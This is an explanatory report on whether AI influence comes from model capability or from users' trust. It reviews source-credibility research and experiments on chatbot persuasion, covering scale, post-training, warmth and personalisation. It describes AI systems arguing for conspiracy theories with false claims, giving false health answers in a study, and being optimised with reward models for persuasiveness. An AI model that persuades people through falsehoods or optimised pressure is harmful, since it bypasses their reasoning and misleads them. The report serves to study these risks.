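# Does AI influence come from model capability or from relationship and trust?

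## What the question asks and how influence is measured

Conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT can change what people believe and do. Researchers have mostly studied this by having people talk for a few minutes with a chatbot they have never used before. Outside the laboratory, many people use the same assistant for months, and some become attached to it. So it is still unclear how much of AI's influence comes from the model's skill at arguing and how much comes from a person's relationship with the assistant and trust in it.

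Two invented cases show the difference between influence from capability and influence from relationship and trust. In the first, an unfamiliar chatbot on a campaign's website argues to a voter for a new housing law, giving figures and answering each of her objections. She leaves half convinced. In the second, a man asks the assistant that has planned his meals and corrected his letters for a year whether to change his pension provider. It replies in one line, without any argument, and he changes provider. The voter would presumably have responded to the same arguments from any other chatbot, whereas the man responded to his year of experience with this assistant.

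Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, point out that persuasion studies tend to use short, isolated conversations with anonymous AI agents. This design leaves out source credibility (how expert and trustworthy an audience believes a source to be), which researchers have long studied in persuasion between people. Short experiments could therefore understate AI's influence if months of use make people more receptive, or overstate it if people learn over that time where an assistant goes wrong.

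### The terms

Influence is the widest term and covers any change in a person's beliefs or behaviour that an AI brings about, intended or not. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion more narrowly, as any influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour. It treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) instead treats manipulation as separate from persuasion, which it defines as giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The wider definition of persuasion is more practical for measurement, since a shift in someone's agreement looks the same whether honest evidence or a misleading figure produced it. The pension case is still influence, but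 it fits neither definition of persuasion well because the assistant may have had no aim beyond answering the question.

Capability means what a model can do in a conversation with someone who has no history with it. Anything that grows with acquaintance therefore counts as relationship and trust. Capability depends on model scale (the size of the model, which researchers measure by the computation used to train it), post-training (later training that shapes how the model behaves once it has learned from text), prompting, and throughput (the amount of text a persuader produces per unit of time).

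Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that the user's perception makes something a human-AI relationship, whether or not the AI feels anything in return. They use three features from the psychology of human relationships that a user might perceive: interdependence (each party's behaviour affects how things turn out for the other), irreplaceability (the relationship would lose its character if someone else took one party's place) and continuity (past exchanges shape later ones). A chatbot that starts afresh in every session offers little of any of these, but one that remembers a user's job interviews from last spring offers at least continuity.

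"Relationship" also covers things that can occur separately. A woman may use a tax assistant because of its track record, meaning the right and wrong advice it has given her, and feel nothing for it. Another user may feel sad whenever a chat with a companion app ends, which is a sign of attachment, but never ask it about money. Personalisation, which means tailoring replies to a user with stored conversations or supplied personal data, can involve both capability and relationship. A campaign can supply a voter's age and party for a first conversation, when no relationship exists yet, while an assistant's memory of past chats both improves its arguments and makes the user feel known.

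Trust is a user's belief that the AI is competent and honest and acts in the user's interest. Reliance is acting on its advice or adopting its answer. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a position paper on explainable AI, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) urge researchers to distinguish trust, an attitude to be measured by questionnaire, from reliance, a behaviour that an observer can record. One measure of reliance is the "weight of advice". Suppose a woman guesses that a house will sell for £200,000, the AI estimates £300,000, and she settles on £260,000. She has moved £60,000 of the £100,000 between her guess and the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.6.

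People are more likely to rely on an AI they trust, but they can also rely on it without trusting it, or trust it without relying on it. A nurse may accept a dosage tool's suggestion she is unsure of because she has no time to check it. A driver may trust her navigation system but ignore it on the roads near her house. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the factors that affect whether trust leads to reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure both, note that people may have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. The distinction matters here because reliance is a form of the influence this report seeks to explain, and trust is only one possible cause. Some researchers have measured trust by counting how often people followed the AI's advice. Trust measured this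 way would appear to explain reliance perfectly, because the same number would be used for both.

### How a persuasion effect is computed

A persuasion effect is a difference between two averages. Suppose researchers recruit a thousand people, have a chatbot argue for the housing law with half of them, and then ask all thousand how far they agree with the law on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who talked to the persuader, the treatment group, average 58. The rest, the control group, average 50. The effect is

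58 − 50 = 8 percentage points (pp).

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, compute their main measure in just this way.

An average rise of eight points on an agreement scale can mean that everyone moved up by 8, or that one person in ten went from 10 to 90 while the others stayed put, so it doesn't show that 8% of people changed their minds. For a yes-or-no act, such as signing a petition, the points do count people. If 20 of every 100 controls sign and 28 of every 100 treated people do, the conversation produced eight extra signatures per hundred people.

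People must be randomly assigned to talk to the persuader or to be in the control group. Those who choose to chat about a housing law may already lean towards it, and comparing them with people who stayed away would mistake that leaning for the chatbot's effect. Random assignment spreads leanings, ages and moods about evenly over both groups. The control group is also needed because comparing the same people before and after can overstate the effect. Suppose the treated people rose 9 points, from 49 to 58. If the controls rose from 49 to 50, one of those 9 points would have come anyway, perhaps from the day's news or from thinking about the question twice.

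The measured effect depends on what the control group does, so effects from studies with different controls can't be compared directly. Many studies use an active control, an activity that resembles the treatment but leaves out the persuasion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had their controls talk with an AI about a neutral topic, which removes any effect of chatting with a machine. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) showed theirs an unrelated video. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs static information cards that already favoured one side, so their effect is what conversation adds to one-sided reading. If cards like that moved the control average in the housing example to 54, the chatbot's measured effect would be 4 pp, even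 though the treated average stayed the same.

Repeating the study with another thousand people would give a slightly different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the study 100 times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true effect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 25 points, then with 500 people in each group the interval around 8 pp runs from about 5 to 11. With 2,000 in each group, it runs from about 6.5 to 9.5. If an interval includes zero, the chatbot may have had no effect.

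An agreement rating is a self-report that commits participants to nothing, and some may give the answer they think the researcher wants. Behavioural measures require more of participants. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as signing a petition only if they went to a separate website and signed a real one with their name and email address. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) includes a study of real-money donations. Asking raters how persuasive a message seems is a much weaker measure. Chen and colleagues object that it captures opinions about the message rather than changes in people's views.

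Some experiments report how often people drop their own answer and adopt the advisor's. Unsure people sometimes switch without being persuaded, so a switching rate of 60% is not a persuasion effect of 60 percentage points. Jones and colleagues set the chance of such a switch at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence between 0 and 1. That chance is zero for someone who is certain, 40% for someone with a confidence of 0.2, and 50% for someone with no confidence.

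### What "comes from" can mean

Even with a sound measure, the claim that influence "comes from" capability or from trust can be read in at least four ways. Capability may have its own effect, so that a more capable model influences strangers more. Trust may have its own effect, so that people accept more from an assistant they trust, whatever the quality of its argument. The two may multiply, so that each increases the other's effect. Or the relationship may matter earlier, by determining which AI a person listens to at all.

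Leaving aside for a moment who gets a hearing, one equation covers the rest:

outcome = a + b·capability + c·trust + d·(capability × trust)

In this simplified example, capability is 0 for a weak model and 1 for a strong one, and trust is 0 for a chatbot the person has never used and 1 for an assistant the person has come to trust. The outcome is agreement with the housing law, and people who hear no argument still average 50. With the invented values a = 52, b = 6, c = 3 and d = 4, average agreement is as follows.

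| | Never used before | Familiar and trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 52 | 55 |
| Strong model | 58 | 65 |

The term a is the result for a weak, unknown chatbot, 2 pp above the controls. The term b is what a stronger model adds among strangers, which brings the result to the 58 of the earlier example. The term c is what trust adds to the weak model. Together a, b and c give 61, and the remaining 4 points are d, the interaction term, which appears only when the model is both strong and trusted. The interaction could also be negative. If people who trust an assistant accept its conclusions without weighing the arguments, better arguments have little effect on them. With d = −3, the strong, trusted assistant would reach 58, the same as the strong, unknown one.

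Capability's share of the influence depends on whether capability or trust is counted first. The weak stranger and the strong, trusted assistant are 13 points apart. If the model is improved first, the improvement adds 6 points and trust then adds 7. If trust is built first, it adds 3 points and the better model then adds 10. Capability's share is therefore 46% or 77%, and nothing in the data favours either order. Francis and Kaufer, in *Beyond Nature vs. Nurture*, recount that when a journalist asked the psychologist Donald Hebb whether genes or environment mattered more to personality, he compared the question to asking whether a rectangle owes more of its area to its length or to its width.

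Researchers sometimes report how much of the variation in a result each factor explains, but Northcott, writing about biologists' use of analysis of variance, argues that the technique is ill-suited to measuring the relative strength of causes. One problem here is that if a study compares a tiny model with a huge one but recruits only strangers, capability will appear to explain all of the influence, because trust did not vary.

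A narrower question does have an answer: how far would agreement move if a developer improved the model by a specific amount, for people with a specific level of trust? In the table, it would move 6 points among strangers and 10 among trusting users. The values b = 6 and c = 3 mean that this upgrade had a larger effect than this amount of familiarity, not that capability is twice as powerful as trust. Two years of daily use might have a much larger effect than ten weeks.

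When trust is a questionnaire score from 1 to 7, b is the effect of capability at a trust score of zero, which nobody can have. Analysts often avoid this by subtracting the average score first. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) warns that the separate effects of capability and trust depend on that choice, though the interaction does not. Whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale used to measure influence, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains. Suppose 10% of people sign a petition after talking to a weak model they don't trust, 20% if the model is strong, 20% if it is trusted and 40% if it is both. There is an interaction in percentage points, because adding the two separate gains to the 10% gives only 30%, but not in ratios, because each factor doubles the rate.

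This arithmetic leaves out whether people receive the message at all. Chen and colleagues borrow from political science the idea that a voter must receive a message before she can accept it. Paid experiments largely ensure that participants receive it. Suppose that the eloquent stranger has an effect of 8 pp but only one person in a hundred opens the chat window. The average effect across everyone is then 0.08 pp. A trusted assistant with an effect of 3 pp, which 40 people in a hundred consult on the same subject, moves the average by 1.2 pp, fifteen times as much. Simon counts getting people's attention among the bottlenecks that limit AI persuasion, though he thinks changing a view they already hold is even harder. Where attention is scarce, a relationship could matter enormously even if c and d are both zero.

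Capability and trust are not always competing explanations, because capability can create trust. A model that answers correctly builds up a good track record. Kirk and colleagues expect AI that remembers its user and carries out tasks for them to deepen familiarity, trust and reliance. Suppose the strong model in the table raises trust from 0 to 0.5 within a few months, while the weak one would have left it at 0. Upgrading to the strong model then adds 6 points directly, 1.5 through trust alone and 2 through the interaction between capability and trust, for a total of 9.5. A one-conversation experiment would detect only the 6. A longer study that statistically held trust constant would leave out part of the better model's effect.

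## Source credibility: classic findings and tests with chatbots

If trust itself adds to influence, the same words should persuade people more when they come from a source they trust. Psychologists have tested this since the mid-twentieth century by attributing one message to different sources, including newspapers, professors and commissions. Researchers who study chatbots have drawn much of their theory from the results.

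### One article, two names

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students in a Yale history course a booklet of four articles on disputed questions. One asked whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic-powered submarine, and the others covered antihistamines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. For the submarine article, some students saw the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class rated trustworthy, and others saw *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper, which 1% rated trustworthy. Each article had a version arguing yes and another arguing no, and either source could plausibly have written either version, so students could not infer the conclusion from the name.

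The students had answered the same opinion questions five days earlier, mixed into what looked like a national survey. They answered them again right after reading and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Sixty-one students attended all three sessions, giving 244 readings of an article to analyse.

Hovland and Weiss calculated the share of readings after which a student had moved towards the article's position, minus the share after which a student had moved away. Immediately after reading, this net change was 23.0% for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. Neither figure is strictly a persuasion effect, because the study had no comparison group that went without an article, but the 16.4-point difference is an estimate of the effect of naming a trusted source rather than a distrusted one.

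The source's name made almost no difference to what students learned. On a quiz of four factual questions per article, they averaged 3.4 correct answers under a trusted name and 3.3 under a distrusted one. They apparently learned what *Pravda* said as well as what Oppenheimer said, but did not believe *Pravda*. The gap in opinion varied a good deal by topic. On submarines, the trusted source had a net effect of 36% and the distrusted source had none. On cinemas, the distrusted source had a slightly larger effect. A film-gossip columnist whom only 21% of students trusted had a net effect of 17%, compared with 13% for *Fortune* magazine. With about 30 readings behind each figure, that difference could easily be due to chance. Students may also have thought a gossip columnist knew about cinemas.

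Four weeks later the gap had gone. The net change for the trusted sources had shrunk by 10.7 points, to about 12%, while that for the distrusted ones had grown by 7.4 points, to 14%. Psychologists call a delayed gain of this kind a sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss proposed that people stop associating a message with its source. Straight after reading, a student who recalls the argument about submarines also recalls that it came from *Pravda*, and discounts it. A month later the student recalls the argument without thinking of *Pravda*, even if they would remember the source when prompted, and so no longer discounts it. Students had not discounted the trusted sources' articles in the first place, so the effect of those articles only faded as students forgot the contents.

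A voter who talks once with a campaign chatbot she distrusts may lose her suspicion before she forgets its arguments, in which case an experiment that measures her opinion at the end of the chat would understate the chatbot's effect. But someone who uses the same assistant every day is repeatedly reminded of the source. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people cannot think about an issue without recalling who took which side, and they were testing whether naming the source again would make people discount its message again. If they were right, daily use should preserve any advantage or handicap an assistant's reputation gives it, though this is an extrapolation because their students saw each source's article only once.

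Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral source for comparison, so the 16.4-point difference could mean that trusted sources gained influence, distrusted sources lost it, or both. They leaned towards the second explanation. If trust works mainly by removing suspicion, a year of good experience with an assistant can add only as much influence as suspicion takes away from a chatbot people have never used. That would be little where people already give an unfamiliar chatbot the benefit of the doubt.

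### When the source outweighs the argument

How much a trusted name helps depends partly on whether the audience has a stake in the subject. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) played 145 University of Missouri students a recording which proposed that final-year students should have to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. Half the students learned that the change might come the following year, and the rest that it might come in ten years, too late to affect them. Half heard eight strong arguments, built on statistics and other data, while the rest heard eight weak ones, such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Half believed that the recording drew on a report by a national commission under a Princeton professor, and the rest that it drew on a report by a class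 at a local high school.

Petty and colleagues combined two ratings of the exam into a standardised score, on which one point is roughly a standard deviation. Averaging their group results gives these effects on agreement:

| | Exam might start next year | Exam might start in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments instead of weak ones | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| Professor's commission instead of school class | +0.1 | +0.7 |

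Students who might have to sit the exam responded to the arguments and hardly at all to who had made them. Among students the exam would not affect, the source mattered about twice as much as the quality of the arguments. Comparing the two rows favors the arguments, which differed more than the sources did. On an 11-point scale, students rated the strong arguments 4.4 points better than the weak ones, but rated the commission only 1.1 points better qualified than the school class. That cannot explain why arguments mattered more in one column and the source mattered more in the other, since students in both columns heard the same arguments and sources.

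Petty and Cacioppo built such findings into the elaboration likelihood model, which has become the usual theory in studies of persuasion by chatbots. "Elaboration" means thinking through the arguments. People who are both motivated and able to do this take the "central route", and whether they change their minds depends on the quality of the arguments. Others take the "peripheral route" and use shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert or seems likeable. Petty and colleagues cite a review which concluded that attitudes formed by the central route last longer and better predict what people later do.

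Likeability works much as expertise does. In an experiment by Chaiken (1980), people with little stake in an issue changed their opinions more when the communicator was likeable, and the number of arguments made no difference. People with a high stake changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, whether or not the communicator was likeable. Petty and colleagues objected that the number of arguments can itself be a shortcut, because a listener can notice that there are many without weighing any of them. This objection matters more with chatbots, which can produce dozens of claims in a few minutes. A user persuaded by such a reply may have weighed the evidence or only been impressed by how much there was.

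The model implies that trust in a familiar assistant should matter most in small everyday choices. Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion at First Sight?*, expect someone casually looking for a recipe to take the peripheral route, so a trusted assistant could also sell them a brand of lemonade. On subjects that matter to the user, the quality of the arguments should count for more and trust for less. But weighing arguments takes ability as well as motivation. Someone choosing a pension provider has good reason to think hard but may be unable to tell a good fund from a bad one, and would then rely on their trust in the adviser. Under the model, a trusted assistant could therefore also have a large effect on serious decisions if they are technical. Petty and colleagues did not test this combination of high motivation and low ability, because all their students knew equally little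 about the exam and could follow the arguments.

### Which kind of trust, and when it backfires

Ischen and colleagues draw on earlier research about organisations and online recommendation systems to divide trust into separate beliefs about an assistant's competence, benevolence (acting in the user's interest) and integrity (honesty and similar principles). Users judge competence by how well the assistant performs, and benevolence and integrity by whether it seems to share their values and motives.

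Months of use should give people a fairly sound view of an assistant's competence on tasks with quick results, which experiments on accuracy have tested directly. A cook, for example, finds out the same evening whether a recipe worked. Someone who follows a pension recommendation may wait decades to find out, and cannot see from the reply whether the company behind the assistant earns a commission. People have less evidence about an assistant's motives and could be judging them by little more than a friendly manner. Ischen and colleagues also expect users who trust an assistant to assess persuasive intent less critically. If so, users would resist an advertisement less inside an assistant's recipe than on a poster.

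The classic experiments mixed these beliefs. Yale students in 1951 presumably saw *Pravda* as dishonest, while Missouri students saw a school class as unqualified. A result for one kind of low credibility may not hold for the other, and people could easily rate a chatbot high on competence and low on benevolence.

*The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (Pornpitakpan, 2004) reviewed five decades of experiments and found that more credible sources usually persuaded better than less credible ones, though in some conditions high credibility was a liability. Pornpitakpan sorted the factors that alter the effect of credibility into five groups: features of the source, the message, the channel, the receiver and the "destination", meaning the kind of change the communicator wants. These findings suggest that a familiar, trusted assistant should be more persuasive on average. One possible exception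 is a user who trusts an assistant so much that she skims its reasons, so that an excellent argument persuades her no more than a poor one.

### What a label, a style and a warm tone do

Experiments with chatbots have mostly varied how the AI appears to people who have just met it. The simplest method is to change the label. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and a co-author in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade each person of the opposite of their starting view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

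Tomaino's explanation is that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI, which has little to do with credibility. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many said it had no real opinions or only fixed, programmed ones. There is little point in arguing with a partner that cannot change its mind, and people who stop producing objections have fewer reasons to resist. The labels show that people's beliefs about their partner made the difference. That these beliefs worked by reducing arguing is a further inference, because people may also stop arguing when they find the case convincing. The question of whether to exercise in the morning or evening is also low-stakes, and the elaboration likelihood model would predict an unusually large effect from any source cue on such a question.

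This mechanism could weaken as a user gets to know an assistant. An assistant that remembers the user's objections, concedes points and revises its advice no longer seems to have a fixed position. If people then begin to argue with it as they would with a colleague, the AI would lose some of its influence over a longer relationship, even as trust in it rises. These experiments don't test this, because every conversation was with a stranger.

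An AI's writing style can also affect how much it seems like a machine. Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the assistant more when it wrote more conversationally. Liao and Sundar traced this to what they call the negative machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions, which people were less likely to apply when the reply was conversational.

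The same experiment varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. Nearly half of those with a choice checked. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so the icon alone did not lower trust. People who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, but this problem does not affect the group that was required to click.

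Liao and Sundar measured how much people trusted the AI and its answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much their views on cancer treatment changed. It does show that a single reply can raise trust. Developers set a model's conversational style through post-training and prompting, so some of what looks like the effect of a relationship could come from that style, which can work on people with no prior relationship with the model.

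These results can both hold because the experiments measured different responses. People gave way more to a partner they believed to be a machine, but they trusted a machine more when it seemed less like one. A user can think it pointless to argue with an AI about exercise and still doubt its medical knowledge. Seeming mechanical may both discourage objections and lower credibility. If so, the balance between these effects would depend on whether the subject is a matter of taste or of fact.

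If warmth and personal attention build trust, and trust persuades, a warm assistant that knows its user should be more persuasive even in one conversation. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested this with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an invented city planning a flood barrier. An expert panel had recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an assistant that argued, from a fixed list of points, that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards, they decided on the budget and rated their confidence again.

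Each person used one of four versions of the assistant, which was warm, contextualised, both or neither. The warm versions opened with praise for the question and added emojis. The contextualised versions said they would explain the matter in terms of the user's work, studies or hobbies, and used analogies from them.

The plain version, without warmth or tailoring, lowered confidence in the experts the most. Adding either warmth or tailoring alone reduced the shift by about 7 points. The version with both shifted confidence 3.6 points less than the plain one, a difference small enough to be chance. Yazan and colleagues suggest three explanations, none of which they tested. Praise and personal references may have revealed an intention to persuade, emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and the analogies may have diluted the arguments, since tailoring made answers about 21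 words longer without adding anything about the budget.

After the conversation, participants in their study answered questions about competent trust (in the assistant's ability) and emotional trust (feeling comfortable relying on it). With the other measures held constant, participants one standard deviation higher in competent trust moved about 0.2 standard deviations further from the experts, while those one standard deviation higher in emotional trust moved about 0.2 standard deviations less far. By that estimate, someone one standard deviation higher on both would have been no more persuaded than average, but someone whose competent trust was high relative to their emotional trust would have been more persuaded.

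Neither kind of trust appears to explain much of the effect of warmth or tailoring on persuasion. Researchers usually test this with a mediation analysis, which multiplies a feature's effect on trust by the association between trust and persuasion. Neither warmth nor tailoring detectably changed trust, so the first estimate and the product were both close to zero. On a standardised scale, the total effect of warmth was −0.157, of which −0.007 ran through trust. The 95% confidence interval for the part through trust was −0.026 to 0.008, which is consistent with only a small contribution. The figures for tailoring were almost the same.

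The test of warmth was mild. Participants rated even the assistants without praise or emojis 4.5 out of 7 for warmth, so the warm versions could add less warmth than their label suggests. A greeting with an emoji is also a poor substitute for the warmth people experience over weeks with a companion app.

The decisions are at least as informative as the confidence ratings. Of the participants who first approved the experts' budget, between 54% and 60% in each condition rejected it after the conversation, while 9.5% of those who first rejected it switched to approval. The study had no control group to show how many would have wavered without the assistant, but wavering alone is unlikely to produce such a lopsided result. After a few minutes with a chatbot, many participants sided with it over a panel of experts, and neither warmth nor tailoring changed how often they did so. The city was invented,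 however, so they had little to lose by switching. Participants who described themselves as more familiar with AI switched more often even though they rated the assistant's competence lower, so their reliance was higher despite lower trust.

### Trust as a result of persuasion

Even the modest link between competent trust and persuasion in that experiment is hard to interpret, because participants rated their trust after making their decision. The conversation that changed their minds could also have changed their opinion of the assistant.

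*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o without its usual safeguards, belief in the theory rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it.

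Participants also rated their general trust in AI technologies like ChatGPT from 1 to 7, before and after the conversation. Trust rose by 0.37 points when the AI argued against the conspiracy theory and by 0.52 when it argued for it. Participants were randomly assigned to the two conditions, so differences in earlier trust cannot account for the gap. The AI's accuracy cannot explain it either, since 26.5% of its relevant claims were false when it promoted a theory, compared with 11.8% when it argued against one. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly believable, so an AI that supported the theory also flattered their judgement. Participants did rate the AI that promoted the theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger.

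The gap in trust is small, and Costello and colleagues had not planned the comparison in advance. When they repeated the experiment with the standard GPT-4o, the difference was in the same direction but just short of statistical significance. Still, even a modest effect in this direction would undermine the usual interpretation of trust scores.

Petty and colleagues recorded a larger effect of argument quality on perceived expertise in 1981 but made little of it. They asked students how well qualified the author of the exam proposal was. Students who believed the professor's commission had written it gave an average of 6.8 out of 11, and those who believed the school class had written it gave 5.7, a difference of 1.1. Students who had heard strong arguments gave 7.6, and those who had heard weak ones gave 4.9, a difference of 2.7. Argument quality therefore affected the author's perceived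 expertise more than twice as much as information about who the author was. Similarly, research by Fragale and Heath, cited in Rozenberg Quarterly's textbook chapter *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, found that people who believed a statement tended to assume it came from a credible source.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose trust has no influence on whether people accept an argument about a housing law. People who find the argument convincing move 12 points towards it and afterwards rate their trust in the chatbot 6 out of 7. Those who don't find it convincing keep their original view and rate their trust 4. A strong model convinces 80 people in 100, and a weak model convinces 30.

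| | Average shift in opinion | Average trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| Weak model | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Difference | 6.0 | 1.0 |

In this example, trust has no effect on persuasion, and the strong model's whole advantage comes from its arguments. A mediation analysis would nevertheless attribute all of that advantage to trust. Within each group, people who report 2 more points of trust have moved 12 points further, or 6 points of opinion per point of trust. The analysis multiplies this 6 by the strong model's 1.0-point advantage in trust and gets 6.0 points, its full advantage in persuasion. Recruiting more participants would not fix the error, which is treating a result of persuasion as its cause.

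Yazan and colleagues acknowledge that their trust scores, taken after the decision, cannot establish trust as a mechanism. The same limit applies to surveys in which people who follow an assistant's advice also say they trust it. To find out what trust causes, researchers have to create it before the conversation in some people and not in others. Hovland and Weiss did this by varying the named source, and an experimenter can also make an adviser right more often for some people than for others.

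Measuring trust beforehand is a weaker remedy, but it does establish that the trust came before the change in belief. When Costello and colleagues pooled their experiments, people who had reported more trust in AI at the start were easier to move in either direction. The gap in final belief between people who heard the AI argue for the theory and those who heard it argue against was about 17 points in the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39 in the quarter who were easiest. Each standard deviation of prior trust went with a gap 5.4 points wider. The result fits the idea that trust makes people receptive. It also fits the simpler idea that some people readily believe anyone who offers them evidence, and that these people also trust AI.

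In the same pooled data, by contrast, people who used AI more often moved 4.2 points less for each standard deviation increase in use. Yet in the flood-barrier experiment, frequent chatbot users reported more trust in the assistant than occasional users did. If both patterns are real, regular users have more trust in chatbots, but something else protects them against persuasion, perhaps experience of chatbots' mistakes. However, Costello and colleagues asked about AI in general, and someone who uses several chatbots every day may have no particular history with any of them.

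## Single-conversation experiments on model size, training and information

If capability matters on its own, a more capable model should persuade strangers more than a weaker one. Researchers can test this without measuring trust by randomly assigning people to different models and comparing how much their opinions change. The first large experiments varied model size, because larger models had done better at many other tasks.

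### Model size and single messages

For *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of 150 to 250 words about ten US political issues. In spring 2024, each of 25,982 Americans gave an opinion on one of the issues. Some had just read one of the AI messages, some had read one by a human researcher, and a control group had read nothing.

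A message from a model of average size for the study, about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a persuasive effect of 5.8 percentage points. Each doubling of the number of parameters added about 0.9 points, so going from 7 billion to 14 billion added as much as going from 150 billion to 300 billion. The most advanced models in the study, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

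Hackenburg and colleagues then looked for what the larger models did better. They found that a simple score for whether a message was legible, on topic and on the assigned side predicted how persuasive it was, while length, readability and emotional or moral language did not reliably do so. Once they adjusted for this score, model size no longer had a clear effect. The leading models already had full marks, so the researchers expected larger ones to be only slightly more persuasive.

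Size still matters despite that adjustment, because only the larger models reliably completed the task. The adjustment suggests that size helped until a model could write a coherent argument, and did little after that. But a short message also gives a better model few chances to show its advantage, because it can't answer the reader's objection or find a figure that addresses her particular worry.

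### Larger models in conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues replaced the message with a conversation. The study ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and included 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although people could stop after two turns without losing pay. A 200-word message from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had an effect of 6.9 pp, and the effect of a conversation with the same model was 3.6 pp larger. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

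Post-training differs from one company to the next, so to isolate the effect of size, the researchers gave open-source models the same further training on 100,000 ordinary dialogues. Among these models, a tenfold increase in training computation was associated with an effect 1.8 percentage points larger (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3). With all the models pooled, the increase was 1.6 points.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimate was only 0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, says persuasiveness rises with scale in both groups, but the interval for the companies' own models is too wide to support that.

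The pooled estimate implies that a model trained with ten times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would have an effect of about 12.2 percentage points rather than 10.6. With a hundred times the computation, the effect would be 13.8 points. At that rate, each extra percentage point requires about 4.3 times as much computation.

Two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be equal in scale and to differ only in their post-training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Based on the fitted line, achieving the same gain from size alone would take about 160 times the computation. The newer version was also more persuasive than two models that were probably much larger. Its effect was 11.8 pp, compared with 10.5 pp for GPT-4.5, which used an estimated five to six times as much computation, and 9.1 pp for xAI's Grok-3, which used about twelve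 times as much.

Scale has a weak effect mainly in the sense that each additional 1.8 pp takes ten times as much computation. Computation rose about 5,000-fold from the smallest to the largest of the uniformly trained models, which at that rate comes to nearly 7 pp, twice the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o. The choice between a tiny model and a very large one should therefore still matter a good deal.

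### Post-training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This produced no clear gain in persuasion (0.3 percentage points).

The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. At each turn, the persuading model drafts 12 replies. If a participant objects that a new housing law will clog the roads, one draft might cite commuting figures, another might tell a story about a family looking for a flat, and a third might concede the point and turn to rents. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each draft and predicts how persuasive the result will be. The participant sees only the highest-scoring reply.

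Hackenburg and colleagues built the reward model by training a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations with known outcomes. It chose from 12 drafts in one experiment and 20 in another. For open-source models, it added 2.3 percentage points to an effect of 7.3 points. The smaller of these models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That increase of about half is close to the 51% they report as the largest gain from post-training. For companies' own models, the gain averaged only 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were more consistent and gave the reward model less to choose between.

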